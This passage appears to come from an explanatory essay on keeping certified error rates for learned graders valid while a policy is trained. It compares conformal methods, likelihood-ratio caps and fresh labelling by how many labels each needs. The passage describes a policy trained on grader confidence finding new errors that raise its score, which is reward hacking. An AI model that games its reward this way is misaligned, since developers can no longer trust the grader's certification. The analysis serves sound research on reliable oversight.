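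Khosravi and Huo tested the method in five runs, using four models that they updated between rounds. The error rate never exceeded the tolerance in 100 replications, and the method released at least half of the answers. However, the tolerances ranged from 15% to 40%, and the replications were shuffled replays of the same five runs. In one run, the loosest safe threshold appeared to become stricter three times over eight rounds of updates, so certificates may not stay valid as the model changes.

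The paper also tests the method on answers arranged in 16 deliberately difficult orders. The method kept the error rate within the tolerance in all 16 but released no answers in 9 of them, contrary to the abstract's claim that it never refused to release answers.

A policy trained on a grader's confidence would be a harder test. Khosravi and Huo trained their models on answers that the reliable program had passed, so training did not reward the policy for raising its confidence score on wrong answers. If confidence is the reward, the policy may find a new error the day after certification, and the product would fall only once enough labelled examples of that error had accumulated. The method also needs a deterministic checker, and developers who could run one on every output would do better to use it as the reward.

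### The cost of a fifty-fold improvement

Suppose a policy solves a certain kind of problem 1% of the time, and its developers hope to raise that to 50%. Correct solutions would have to become 50 times as likely. The table shows what each method would require, treating all solutions of one kind as a single output and assuming a 95% standard where one applies.

| Method | What the improvement requires | New gold labels during training | Labels on abstained outputs |
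|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted conformal prediction | About 950 calibration labels for a finite interval | None | Yes, in the calibration set |
| Cap on the likelihood ratio | A cap of at least 50, so errors that start at 0.1% could reach 5% | None | No |
| Source critic | Solutions that still look typical of the data | None | No |
| Conservative scoring | A deduction of up to 49c from correct solutions | None | No |
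| Reweighted reward model | Weights of up to 2,500 on preference pairs | None | No |
| Fresh labels at 20 checkpoints | No limit on movement | At least 2,340 | Only to loosen the threshold |
| Conformal Selective Acting | Certified thresholds that stay safe | At least 260 accepted outputs per certification | Yes, to loosen the threshold |

The methods that need no new labels all become stricter or less reliable as the policy changes. They work best when the policy barely changes, which is also when it learns least. Collecting fresh labels avoids this drawback, but developers have to keep doing it throughout training.

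Combining the two could require far fewer labels than either a very large calibration set or constant labelling. Developers could let each output become at most twice as likely, label a new sample of accepted outputs, and then allow another doubling. If the error rate among accepted outputs is below 2.5% at each check, and the grader doesn't start accepting fewer outputs, the rate can't exceed 5% before the next check. Making a 500-token solution 20,000 times as likely would take 15 stages. With 226 accepted outputs per stage and no errors among them, this would take 3,390 labels, compared with 380,000 for a single calibration set collected at the start. The grader would have to be very accurate to pass every check, and none of these studies has tried the combination on a language model.
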